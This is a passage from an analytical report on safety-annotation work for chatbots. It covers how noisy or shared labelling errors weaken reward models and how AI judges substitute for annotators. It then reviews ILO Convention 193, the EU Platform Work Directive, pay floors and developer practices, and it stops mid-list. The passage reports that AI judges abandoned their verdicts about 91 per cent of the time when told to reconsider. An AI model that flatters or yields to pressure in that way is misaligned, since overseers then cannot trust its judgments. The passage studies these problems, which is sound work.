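| Everyone misreads the same 10% of items | 80% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Only one annotator in five recognises the harm | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

Checking how often annotators agree would not reveal the shared misreadings either.

Hurrying can also lead annotators to make the same errors. They may all prefer the longer or more confident reply, and the reward model would then score length or confidence as if it were quality. Wu found a weak correlation of 0.16 between length and score in a reward model trained on Anthropic's published comparisons. That correlation doesn't necessarily reflect an error, since longer replies are sometimes better.

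Annotators who secretly use the same chatbot have the same problem. If two of three copy a wrong answer from it, they outvote the third. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators do this, about the share found in one study of written summaries, and the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time. Two or more of the three would be copying on about 22 per cent of items, and the majority's accuracy would fall only from 89.6 to 87.5 per cent. The greater danger is that the chatbot's mistakes are concentrated in one kind of harm, which the labels would then consistently miss.

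Rare harms are difficult to label, even for careful annotators. If one reply in 100 is dangerous, someone who marks everything safe is right 99 per cent of the time. Two people who each flag 1 per cent of replies at random will agree on about 98 per cent of all replies, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, will be about zero.

The last row of the table also shows that a larger vote can make labels less accurate when a harm takes expertise to spot. If only one annotator in five would notice that a reply recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, adding annotators makes the majority less likely to be right. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, did not know whether their workers could tell if instructions for making bombs and drugs would work. Hiring a pharmacist or a chemist would help more than adding five generalists.

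A correct label can also teach a model to give unsafe replies. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers used GPT-4o-mini to check two public safety datasets. In one, PKU-SafeRLHF, it classified 82.2 per cent of the preferred replies as unsafe. The labels recorded which of two replies was safer, and often both were unsafe. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of the original 92,840. GPT-4o-mini will have made some mistakes, but they seem unlikely to explain a figure as high as 82.2 per cent.

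### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers can measure how much errors matter by corrupting labels on purpose. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) tested this on two tasks, using a win rate where anything above 50 per cent meant that training had helped. When fewer than 30 per cent of labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45 per cent of the labels were wrong.

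Wu trained two small reward models on 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons, after swapping the preferred and rejected replies in up to half of them. With 10 per cent swapped, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of good and bad replies shrank much faster, halving when about 16 per cent of the comparisons were swapped for the smaller model and about 33 per cent for the larger one.

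The formula for preferences explains why the two measures diverge. If careful people would always choose reply A over reply B but 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, the best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is 2.2 points. The gap falls to 1.4 points when 20 per cent are wrong and to 0.4 when 40 per cent are. The reward model still ranks A above B, so a developer who checked only the rankings would see little wrong, but training pushes the chatbot less strongly towards A.

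Wu also tested how swapping labels affects which replies a reward model selects. A chatbot wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the reply it scored highest. With half of the labels swapped, the selected replies were no better than random ones, according to the reward model trained on the original labels. The corrupted reward model's own scores still rose as the number of replies grew, so they did not reveal the problem.

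Swapping the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the clearest difference between replies did limited damage, while swapping those on the 30 per cent with the smallest difference nearly destroyed the signal. Swapping every close call is a harsher test than ordinary carelessness, because an annotator who guessed would still get about half of them right. It would better represent a group of annotators who all had the wrong rule for borderline cases.

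*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results for safety. The researchers trained a larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, on comparisons that also recorded how strong each preference was. They replaced some labels with random ones and then tested the model on two standard benchmarks that each include safety questions.

| Labels replaced at random | Safety accuracy, RewardBench | Safety accuracy, RM-Bench |
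|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| 25% | 88.5% | 83.9% |
| 50% | 87.8% | 82.6% |
| 75% | 74.3% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 48.0% | 39.8% |

The noise was milder than these percentages suggest. A random label on a seven-point scale reverses a preference only three times in seven, so replacing half of the labels reversed about 21 per cent of them. These results are therefore closer to Wu's than they appear, especially since Wu found that rankings survived much better than score gaps.

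Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences withstand label noise well because their signal is clearer. That is plausible for obvious cases, such as choosing between a reply that helps with a burglary and one that refuses. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, accuracy fell from 72.8 to 54.8 per cent when three-quarters of the labels were random. Questions about subtle harms may be more like those than like the average safety question, but the experiment did not test this.

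In all these experiments, the researchers added errors to datasets that already had some. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's published comparisons are noisy, close to the 37 per cent of cases in which Anthropic's researchers and workers disagreed. Both figures may include comparisons on which reasonable people differ, so neither measures carelessness.

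### Honest disagreement about what is harmful

Harvey and colleagues separate five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. These problems look the same in a spreadsheet of labels but need different remedies. A developer can retrain an annotator who makes careless errors and rewrite an ambiguous guideline. If annotators understand the guideline and still disagree about whether a joke is harmful, the developer has to decide whose judgment counts.

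Annotators' identity can affect what they notice. Munir and colleagues cite research finding that annotators were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites a similar argument that a majority vote can be systematically wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the annotators. If one annotator in five belongs to the targeted group, and only those annotators recognise a coded insult, a majority vote among five annotators will nearly always record it as harmless.

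When annotators disagree, RLHF can train a chatbot to follow only the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators think a joke about religion is fine and 40 per cent find it offensive. The reward model will score the joke about 0.4 points above a polite refusal. It would do the same if everyone preferred the joke but 40 per cent had clicked the wrong button. Training can then push the chatbot to tell such jokes nearly every time. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes research that found preference training rewarded decisive choices equally whether annotators agreed or not.

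*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement among raters when training a model to be less toxic. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than a majority vote did. Using only items on which everyone agreed worked worst, reducing toxicity about a quarter as much as the majority vote. Part of the difference could come from the amount of training data, since requiring full agreement discards every contested item.

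A developer can partly separate carelessness from disagreement by showing annotators the same items again. Someone who clicked at random will contradict their first answer more often than someone with a settled view. But people may not have settled preferences between similar replies. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot replies and explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the screen presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the time, and many justified a choice they had not made.

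That suggests many of these preferences are weak. It does not mean 91 per cent of preference labels are wrong, because a real platform records the original click. Better pay might get people to read both replies more carefully, but it cannot create a strong preference when the replies are about equally good.

### What AI feedback has replaced

Developers increasingly use AI models to make judgments that annotators once made. *Decoding Alignment* describes the best-known approach, Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes principles and has a model produce replies that follow them. Training then contrasts those replies with ones the model wrote without the principles. A newer method, deliberative alignment, also uses model-written data to train how a model reasons before it answers.

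An AI can also rate responses for harm. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes an example of the instructions for such a rater. The instructions describe the model as an expert rater of harmful responses and require it to answer yes or no after considering whether a reply is offensive, assists a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without care. A developer might ask a human annotator much the same questions.

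Labeling with an AI model avoids fatigue, fear of deactivation and the need to protect annotators from disturbing text. But if one model labels a whole dataset, the same errors recur throughout it. Combining five votes from that model removes some random variation but doesn't correct its systematic errors.

AI judges can also be easy to sway. Wu told 13 models that the reply they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched its choice 91.4 per cent of the time. These models are weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and nobody argues with the judge in a normal labelling run. The result is therefore more a warning about reliability than an estimate of how many labels would be wrong.

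Research on safety training still depends on human labels in 2026. Wu, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* all use Anthropic's comparisons from 2022, most of which came from workers on MTurk, a marketplace that has since closed. People also check labels that a model has suggested, but Munir and colleagues note that these checks often cover only a sample because the datasets are too large to review in full.

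It is much less clear how much human labelling the leading developers still buy for safety. *Decoding Alignment* covers documents from five of them up to August 2025 and finds that, in recent documents, the developers often do not disclose how they collected human feedback.

If people mainly check AI judges, they label fewer replies, but each label may matter more. Suppose one AI judge is right 95 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent, and a developer compares them on 500 replies that people have labelled. If those people are right 80 per cent of the time and err independently of the judges, they will agree with the better judge on about 77 per cent of replies and with the worse one on about 74 per cent. In a sample of 500, chance could easily hide a three-point difference, and the developer might choose the worse judge to label a million replies.

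### Whether pay or legal status affects a model's safety

None of these studies varied annotators' pay or legal status and then measured the safety of a model trained on their labels. The argument that contractor status makes chatbots less safe therefore combines separate findings that payment terms can change how carefully people work and that wrong labels can weaken a reward model. The first findings come mostly from tasks such as proofreading and spotting planets, and the second from errors that researchers introduced with software.

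Combining the two results gives a rough idea of how much hourly pay might improve a model. In the planet experiment, the share of marked dips that were real was about five percentage points higher under hourly pay than under a piece rate. If hourly pay also removed five points of error from preference labels, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* implies that win rate would rise by less than about five points, as long as fewer than 30 per cent of labels were wrong. That would be useful, but a developer might gain more from clearer guidelines or from specialists who recognise rare harms.

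The estimate could be too low if piece rates give annotators the same bad habits, because neither voting nor a larger dataset would remove the errors they share. It could be too high if the developer already catches most careless work or uses human labels only for occasional checks.

A developer could test the link directly by randomly assigning annotators to hourly pay or a piece rate, training one model on each group's labels and having specialists red-team both. Testing legal status would be harder, because the developer would have to hire some annotators as employees with the same pay and tasks as the contractors. Cost should not be the main obstacle to the pay experiment. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that the crowdwork for all 38,961 of their red-team attempts cost at least $60,000.

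## Laws that would change annotators' status or pay

American courts consider annotators' status one lawsuit at a time, and the best-known suits have settled without a ruling. Legislators can change the rules for everyone at once. They can make it easier for contractors to be classified as employees and so qualify for the minimum wage, or set a pay floor that covers contractors too. They can also leave status and pay unchanged and give all platform workers procedural rights, such as an explanation when a platform closes their account and a chance to challenge the decision.

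Suppose a platform pays $12 an hour for time on tasks, and a contractor spends 20 hours a week on tasks and 10 hours waiting for them. The table shows what the contractor would earn under different rules if the legal minimum were $15 an hour and the amount of work stayed the same.

| Rule | Pay for the week | Pay per hour, including waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $240 | $8 |
| Procedural rights only | $240, plus any wrongly withheld pay | $8 or slightly more |
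| $15 minimum for time on tasks | $300 | $10 |
| $15 minimum for all 30 hours | $450 | $15 |

The figures would be the same whether the $15 minimum were an employee's minimum wage or a floor for contractors. This worker's pay depends more on which hours the law counts than on which status it gives.

### What Convention 193 requires

On 12 June 2026 the ILO, the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted Convention 193. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work. Government, employer and worker delegates voted 406 to 8 in favour, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand were the only governments to vote against it, according to Vogt, a lawyer at the workers' rights organisation Solidarity Center. India, where many annotators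 live, and Britain abstained, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global*.

Article 1 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers platforms that use automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work, online or at a particular location. It covers workers on these platforms whatever their employment status. RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes the solidarity economy, lists data labelling and content moderation among the kinds of work included. Outlier and Mercor would almost certainly count as platforms. An outsourcing firm like Sama would count only if it used automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate its annotators' work.

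Under Article 2, a state can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if covering them raises "special problems of a substantial nature". It must consult employers and workers first and give the ILO its reasons. A government that wanted to attract annotation companies might try to use this exception.

Article 9 of the Convention requires states to make sure that workers have the correct status, "guided mainly by the facts" of how they work and get paid. The clause in MTurk's agreement that called every worker an independent contractor would therefore not have determined their status. But the Convention does not specify which facts make someone an employee, so two countries could classify the same annotator differently under it.

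Pay still depends on employment status. Under Article 10, employees must receive at least the minimum wage, if their country has one. For everyone else, states need only "give consideration" to a minimum. A country that considered a minimum and rejected it would still comply with the Convention, even if its contractors earned $2 an hour. All workers must receive what they are owed on time and in full, but the contract largely determines how much a contractor is owed.

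Article 15 covers automated decisions. On request, a worker can get a written explanation of a significant decision that harms their working arrangements and access to work. They can also seek a review if the platform withholds money due to them, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement. The platform must ensure "appropriate human involvement".

These rights would have helped MTurk workers whose accounts an algorithm suspended, but they would have done little about rejected work. Article 15 doesn't cover human decisions, such as when a requester read a harm rating and rejected it. Amazon could also have argued that it owed no money, because its rules did not require payment for rejected tasks. Outlier workers allege that their pay stopped when a task ran over its time limit. That decision looks automated, but Scale could still say that the contract required no pay after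 the limit.

The Convention also gives contractors some health protection, which American workplace safety law does not. Article 4 requires countries to take measures against work-related illness among all platform workers. Article 5 lets these workers leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents "an imminent and serious danger to their life or health", without undue consequences. An annotator who feels close to a breakdown after a day of abuse reports might meet that standard. The standard would be harder to apply to distress that builds up over months, because each task on its own may not seem dangerous enough.

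The Convention binds only states that ratify it. It comes into force 12 months after two states register their ratifications, and it binds each later state 12 months after that state registers. No state is known to have ratified it by early December 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) shows no date of entry into force. In September, unions in Mauritius were still asking their government to ratify, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. If two states registered ratifications in December 2026, the Convention would take effect for them in December 2027.

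### How much workers won

People who wanted a strong treaty disagree about whether they got one. De Stefano (2026), a law professor who discloses having assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, gives one of the more favourable readings in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. Sangam Tripathy, an adviser to a federation of Indian app drivers' unions, goes through the text article by article in Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* and counts Articles 9, 10, 15 and 19 as losses for workers.

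Tripathy objects that employers got "primarily" weakened to "mainly" in Article 9 and got "among other elements" added, a phrase platforms could use to bring in considerations that favour them. Vogt replies that the French and Spanish texts, which have equal authority, use words that translate as "primarily". De Stefano reads the "other elements" as further evidence of how people really work, so a platform could not use them to contradict the facts. Vogt and De Stefano are more convincing, since an article about getting status right would make little sense if a contract could override the facts. But Vogt accepts that Article 9 does not require states to presume that platform workers are employees, and without that presumption an annotator may have to prove their status in court.

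Commentators disagree less about Article 10. De Stefano welcomes it because it at least brings contractors' pay within the scope of wage policy. Tripathy points out that it still allows crowdworkers to be paid piece rates below the minimum wage, and the text supports that reading. Subasinghe (2026), legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, notes that states will have to report to the ILO on what they have done to consider a minimum for contractors. This requirement could embarrass a government that ignored the question, but it would not raise pay.

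Subasinghe also discusses unpaid time, which the Convention does not directly address. Older ILO conventions count the hours when a worker is at the employer's disposal as working time, and Subasinghe argues that this includes time spent waiting for a task. The argument would help annotators whose platform requires them to stay online and respond at once, but it is weaker for those who leave a browser tab open while doing other things.

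The dispute over Article 15 is about what "human involvement" means. De Stefano argues that a review must involve a person who can look at the facts and reverse the decision, because a system that reruns the same data and rules has not reviewed anything. Bot Populi, a publication on digital policy, warns that a state could accept a procedure in which someone approves whatever the software decided. It also notes that the right to review may not cover task allocation, ranking or pricing. An annotator whose queue suddenly emptied might therefore get an explanation but no review.

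The negotiating record may not settle the matter because, as De Stefano reports, the employers' and workers' spokespersons agreed on several of the disputed provisions, including Article 15, in private. The ILO also ran out of time to discuss a Recommendation that would have given states more detailed guidance, and Tripathy expects the Recommendation to take another two or three years. Until then, national legislators will largely decide what effect Article 15 has.

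Article 19 especially matters to annotators because many work for companies abroad. Under it, unless national law or a treaty provides otherwise, the law of the country where someone works should "preferably" govern their terms, "taking into account the contractual arrangements". Tripathy fears that platforms will use this wording to impose a foreign law through the contract. De Stefano answers that Article 21 guarantees easy access to remedies, so states should not enforce a clause that sends someone in Nairobi to a court in California over $200. States can write that protection into their own laws, but the Convention does not clearly require it.

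Article 17 prohibits deactivation on "discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds". De Stefano and Vogt both think "unlawful" can include acting in bad faith. If courts agreed, a clause like Amazon's, which let it close an account for any reason, would protect a platform much less if it acted arbitrarily. Otherwise, Article 17 would add little protection for an annotator who lost an account to a faulty security check.

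### What the EU directive adds

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) is closer to having practical effects. The EU adopted it in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers anyone who does platform work in the EU, wherever the platform is based. *EU Platform Work Directive*, written by Parekh and Bell and published by the employers' law firm Littler, lists four conditions that a platform must meet. It must provide its service at least partly by electronic means, do so at a customer's request, organise paid work as an essential part of the service, and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them.

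The directive should therefore cover an annotator in Lisbon who rates chatbot answers for an American platform, if software assigns or monitors the work. It does not cover an annotator in Nairobi, even if the client is a French AI company. It also applies when a platform hires people through an intermediary, so a platform could not avoid it by adding a staffing firm.

The directive's main change is a presumption of employment. *EU Platform Work Directive* (Alvarado Caycho, 2026) explains that the law presumes an employment relationship once facts indicate control and direction, as each country's law defines them. The platform must then prove that the person is not an employee. This is weaker than California's presumption, which does not require workers to show any control first.

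If the annotator in Lisbon can show that the platform takes screenshots, chooses the next project and cuts pay when a task runs late, that would probably be enough to trigger the presumption. The platform could respond that the annotator sets their own hours and works for its competitors. A specialist who negotiates a fee for a two-month project might never trigger the presumption.

Lawyers expect the effect to vary by country. Barry Reynolds of Littler's Irish office tells Parekh and Bell that platforms will often rebut the presumption of employment, partly because someone who does not have to do the work personally cannot be an employee in Ireland. That defence suits platforms whose couriers can send a substitute, but it would not help a platform that bans annotators from sharing their accounts. Magali Marguerite of Littler's French office expects the shift in the burden of proof to bring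 more lawsuits.

Even so, most platform workers would probably stay self-employed. According to Social Europe's *Platform work directive*, the European Parliament estimated that a presumption of employment would reclassify 5.5 million people, about 13 per cent of the 43 million platform workers then expected by 2025. The article appeared before the EU agreed the final text, which left the criteria for the presumption to member states. There is no known estimate for annotators alone.

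Most of the rules on automated management also protect the genuinely self-employed, so they matter to more people. Platforms must tell people which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and may not process data about their emotional state or private conversations. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the account holder can ask for a written explanation and a review. This is stricter than Convention 193, which requires human involvement but does not say that a person must make the original decision.

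The directive also fills a gap in European data protection law. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* notes that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation focuses on decisions based solely on automated processing. A platform might avoid that rule by having a manager glance at each recommendation to deactivate a worker.

The directive does not set a wage. Annotators who become employees get the national minimum wage, if their country has one. Those who stay self-employed get better information about their pay rate, which may still be too low to live on.

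It is not yet clear how many of the 27 member states met the deadline. Parekh and Bell found earlier in the year that several had not published a draft law. Germany had not published one by 28 September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), although its upper house had asked the government for a bill three days earlier. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps. Spain and Belgium already had presumptions of employment, but Spain's covers only delivery work, so it does not help Spanish annotators.

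A directive binds states rather than companies, so if a government is late to turn it into national law, annotators there generally cannot enforce it against a platform until the law passes. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) has also warned that badly drafted national laws could give workers "empty rights on paper".

### Pay floors for people who stay contractors

A government can require minimum pay for workers without classifying them as employees. Subasinghe lists Australia, France, New York City and British Columbia as places that have extended pay protection to platform workers who are not employees. The best-known of these rules cover drivers and couriers. Other platform laws have the same limit. Uruguay's, passed in 2025, covers only delivery and passenger transport, according to PDELC's *ILO approved Convention on work based on digital platforms*. Evidence on how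 pay floors work therefore comes from drivers and couriers rather than annotators.

New York City introduced a minimum of $17.96 an hour for food couriers in December 2023, calculated to cover time spent waiting for orders as well as delivering them. The city reported that couriers' hourly earnings, including tips, were more than 50% higher in early 2024 than a year earlier. Platforms responded by limiting when couriers could log in, because idle couriers now cost them money. Some also began asking customers for tips only after they had ordered. The earnings figures are a year-on-year comparison, so other changes in the market may have contributed to the rise. They also do not show what happened to couriers who could no longer log in when they wanted.

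Seattle's law, which took effect in January 2024, set a minimum payment for each delivery based on its time and distance. An, Garin and Kovak (2025) found in *Delivering Higher Pay?* that pay per delivery rose, although lower tips offset part of the increase. Couriers who had already been working a lot completed fewer deliveries and spent more time waiting without pay, and their monthly earnings did not rise. The researchers attribute this to better-paid deliveries attracting more couriers, who had to share the available orders until the job was worth about as much as before.

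The same thing could easily happen on an annotation platform. Suppose legislators want annotators to earn $15 an hour, and annotators spend two-thirds of their time on tasks. The legislators set the rate for task time at $22.50 to make up for the unpaid third. If the higher rate attracts so many people that each spends only half their time on tasks, the effective hourly wage falls to $11.25. Annotation platforms can recruit online from many countries, so they may attract newcomers even faster than a delivery app in one city.

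A pay floor that covers all the time people are logged in avoids this problem, but it gives the platform a reason to limit log-ins. If it did, annotators could no longer open the site at any hour and look for work. Those who still got shifts would earn more per hour and waste less time, but people who cannot plan ahead would be the most likely to lose out.

The type of minimum pay could also affect the quality of the labels. A minimum payment per task, like any rise in a piece rate, still rewards annotators for hurrying, while a minimum based on time worked weakens that incentive unless the platform responds with quotas. Nobody has measured how either kind of minimum affects the accuracy of safety labels.

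Mexico has used an income threshold instead. *Mexico Moves to Protect Platform Workers’ Rights* reports that the law treats platform workers as employees once they earn more than the monthly minimum wage, about $415. Someone earning $15 an hour would reach that threshold after about 28 hours of work in a month, and someone earning $5 an hour would reach it after 83. If the same rule applied to annotators, it would exclude occasional workers, but also people who work long hours for very low pay and arguably need protection most.

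### Work that can move abroad

A pay floor for annotators could lead to more job losses than the same floor for couriers. Clients can buy preference comparisons from people in another country, but someone still has to deliver meals in New York if couriers' pay rises there.

The theory of monopsony described earlier suggests that a pay floor need not reduce the amount of work. If a label is worth $1.10 to a requester who pays 10 cents for it, the requester still gains 90 cents when the law raises the price to 20 cents. At the elasticity that Dube and colleagues estimated on MTurk, doubling the price would also lead workers to offer about 7 per cent more labels. But the requester will pay 20 cents only if equally good labels aren't available for less elsewhere. If the requester can replace local workers with people in a country without the floor, local workers may lose their jobs even where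 the requester has monopsony power over them.

If clients chose annotators on price alone, American annotators would have lost most of their work long ago. American contractors who worked on ChatGPT earned several times as much as Sama's employees in Kenya, although the difference in cost to OpenAI was smaller because Sama charged it far more than it paid its annotators. Clients also pay for knowledge that they cannot get everywhere. An annotator needs to know something about Ohio to judge whether a chatbot's legal advice could harm a tenant there, and needs to understand Portuguese to rate insults in that language.

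If a country sets a pay floor, the annotation most likely to move abroad is work that needs little local knowledge, such as drawing boxes around cyclists. Many safety-relevant labels would be harder to move without losing quality. But a client can overlook that loss, because annotators in the new country may agree with one another and still miss a slur that is common in the old one. A pay floor could therefore raise wages for some annotators and make part of a safety dataset worse.

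Convention 193 would reduce this problem only slightly. If both Kenya and the United States ratified it, employees in each country would have to receive that country's minimum wage, so the large difference in labour costs would remain. Procedural rights are less likely to drive work away, because explaining a deactivation adds little to a platform's cost per label. Widespread ratification would also leave fewer places where a platform could avoid those duties.

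A government could instead require companies that buy labels to pay annotators a minimum rate wherever they live. That would remove the gain from moving work to a country with weaker laws, but it would be hard to enforce through several layers of subcontractors. Neither Convention 193 nor the EU directive does this, and developers have so far been free to decide whether to require a minimum in their contracts.

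Higher labour costs could also lead a developer to replace annotators with an AI judge. For simple labels, this might not make the model less safe, but the annotators would lose that income.

### The case for contractor status

Contractor status lets a platform offer work to almost anyone, in any amount, without committing to a schedule. Someone who looks after a disabled child can label for 20 minutes and stop when the child wakes. A person with chronic fatigue can work on a good day and take the next three off without asking for leave or explaining their illness to a manager. Few ordinary jobs are this flexible. If a law led platforms to hire fewer people and give them fixed shifts, these workers could lose the only paid work they can do.

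Employing someone also has fixed costs. Suppose payroll, record-keeping and registration cost a platform $30 a month for each employee. That adds 30 cents an hour for someone who works 100 hours a month, but $10 an hour for someone who works three. The platform would have good reason to give the work to regulars and drop everyone else. On MTurk a small minority of workers probably did most of the tasks, so a platform could drop most of its annotators and lose relatively little output.

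Many workers value what contractor status gives them. Most of the American MTurk workers Moss and colleagues surveyed preferred the platform to a retail or food-service job. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) estimated from Uber's records that drivers gained more than twice as much from choosing their hours as they would have from less flexible arrangements. The paper compared ways of scheduling the work, so its result is about flexible hours and not about contractor status as such.

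The MTurk survey likewise did not ask people to choose between contractor and employee status for the same work at the same hours. Respondents may have wanted to avoid commuting and customers, which an employee who works from home also avoids. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, offered applicants for call-centre jobs different combinations of pay and conditions. Most would not accept lower pay for flexible hours, but on average applicants would give up about 8 per cent of their pay for the option to work from home. People who choose gig work may care more about their hours than these applicants did.

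Employee status does not legally require fixed hours. Mexico's law guarantees platform employees the right to set their own. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform* addresses whether the Convention will make platform work less flexible, but it answers mainly that states have flexibility in how they apply it. That offers little reassurance to people who need to work at night.

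Evidence from New York suggests that the flexibility argument is strongest against rules that make platforms pay for waiting time. It is weaker against minimum pay for time on tasks, which gives platforms no reason to control when people log in. It barely applies to procedural rights, because a carer can work at odd hours whether or not the platform must explain deactivations. Annotators with little choice about when they work also have less flexibility to lose. Most crowdworkers in the ILO's 2017 survey wanted more work than they had, which suggests that many logged in when tasks were available rather than when it suited them.

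Disabled people and carers also have the most to gain from some of these laws. Someone who cannot take another job cannot easily refuse a low piece rate, and would find it especially hard to recover from a sudden deactivation. A legislator wanting to protect them could start with minimum pay for task time and a right to human review, and require platforms to pay for waiting only when they tell people to stay available. This would leave some time unpaid, and Seattle's experience suggests it might not raise monthly earnings by much.

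Researchers could use the EU's uneven timetable to measure these effects. Some countries will apply the presumption of employment months or years before others, while the same platforms recruit annotators in both groups. Researchers could compare annotators' hourly earnings, paid hours and access to tasks before and after each country's law takes effect, and check whether platforms stop accepting new workers in the countries that act first. They would need records of time and pay that, for most annotation platforms, only the companies hold.

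## What AI developers and platforms could change themselves

AI developers and platforms could improve annotators' pay and conditions without waiting for a law. Most of the changes would cost little per label, but companies have rarely tested whether better pay and conditions also improve the labels.

### Paying for measured time

Hourly pay removes the reward for hurrying, and workers no longer earn less when a task is slow. In the planet-spotting experiment it also improved accuracy, but each graph cost 40 per cent more. No known study has repeated that comparison with harm ratings, so a developer would be paying extra for a plausible but unproven benefit.

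Requesters can also keep piece rates and use measured time to set them. *Fair Work* (Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein, 2019) describes a script that requesters could add to an MTurk task with one line of code. The script asked workers how long the task had taken, combined their answers and paid a bonus if the reward fell short of a minimum hourly wage. If a harm rating paid 10 cents and took a minute, the requester would have to pay a 15-cent bonus to reach $15 an hour, plus a 3-cent fee to Amazon.

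In tests, the script set fair payments more accurately than requesters did, and workers reported times close to those observed. But it covered only time on the task, so time spent searching for work stayed unpaid. It also helped only workers whose requesters chose to install it, and it stopped being useful when MTurk closed.

Prolific has long required researchers to pay at least £6 ($8) an hour, and it asks them to top up the payment if a study takes longer than they estimated. The minimum prevents pay as low as the worst rates on MTurk, but £6 is only about half of Britain's minimum wage for adults.

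### Training, tests and rejected work

Five hours of paid training at $20 an hour would cost a platform $100 per annotator. That adds 50 cents per hour worked if the annotator stays for 200 hours, but $2.50 if they stay for 40, so the platform would have a reason to keep people longer. Paid qualifying tests can cost nearly as much, because most of the money may go to applicants who fail. If one in four passes a one-hour test paid at the same rate, the platform spends $80 per recruit. It could limit this expense by testing only as many people as it expects to need, which would also spare applicants from qualifying for projects that never offer them work.

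Some platforms have made smaller changes. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores online work platforms, reports that Appen has reduced its unpaid assessments and that Remotasks has started paying workers for the time they spend loading and reviewing a task before annotating it. Clear instructions can improve labels considerably, as they did in the wheelchair-access experiment, but no known study compares paid with unpaid training.

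Giving reasons for rejections and hearing appeals is also fairly cheap. Suppose a client rejects 1 per cent of 100,000 labels and workers appeal half of the rejections. Reviewing the 500 appeals at three minutes each would take 25 hours and cost $500 at $20 an hour. But workers have to know that they can appeal, and 40 per cent of those Fairwork surveyed did not know of any appeal process. Two platforms in its study, Elharefa and Terawork, let workers redo a rejected job at least once.

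*Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022) reports that DeepMind banned its research teams from rejecting large numbers of tasks without reason and required them to pay for workers' time unless there was clear evidence of fraud. Such a rule protects honest workers from losing pay unfairly, but it also removes a penalty for carelessness. A client that adopts it needs another way to check quality, such as test items with known answers.

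### Steadier teams and less exposure

Keeping a team together between projects is expensive. Suppose a developer has 100 trained annotators who each work 30 hours a week at $20 an hour. Paying them half their usual wage during a four-week gap would cost $120,000, while giving 100 replacements five hours of paid training would cost $10,000. Spending the extra $110,000 makes commercial sense only if the experienced team produces much better safety labels, which nobody has shown. A developer might still spend it because it thinks annotators shouldn't bear the whole cost of its uneven demand.

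Guaranteed notice is a cheaper option. Annotators on a project like Mercor's Musen could have planned around a firm end date, or a few weeks' pay if the client stopped early. xAI promised similar pay to the annotators it dismissed.

Daily limits on disturbing material protect each annotator but expose more people. If a project needs 240 hours of reading about abuse each day, 40 people could do six hours each or 120 people could do two. Training the extra 80 people would cost about $8,000 at the rates above. The limit reduces total harm only if the sixth hour does more damage than the first, which researchers have not yet established for annotators.

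Changing how software displays images can make them less distressing to review. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tried greyscale and blurring with reviewers doing their normal work at Google. Greyscale reduced the emotional impact, but full blurring made the work difficult. Neither would help people who have to read written accounts of abuse.

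Giving annotators an hour of paid time for counselling each week would add about 3 per cent to a 30-hour week's wages, plus the counsellor's fee. There is little good evidence on how much counselling helps annotators. The African moderators complained that managers learned what they had said in sessions, which suggests that the counsellor should at least be independent of the employer. Letting annotators skip items without losing pay would help too. Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers could skip conversations and were paid by the hour, and they reported very little distress.

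### DeepMind's rules for buying labels

Jindal's case study is the most detailed public account of an AI developer changing how it buys annotation. It is not an independent audit, because it comes from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that developed the rules with DeepMind, one of its partners.

DeepMind already had an ethics committee for experiments on people. The committee's rules assumed that participants could leave freely and that their pay did not depend on completing a task successfully. Those assumptions do not fit most annotation work, so DeepMind wrote separate guidelines, only two pages long. They require research teams to:

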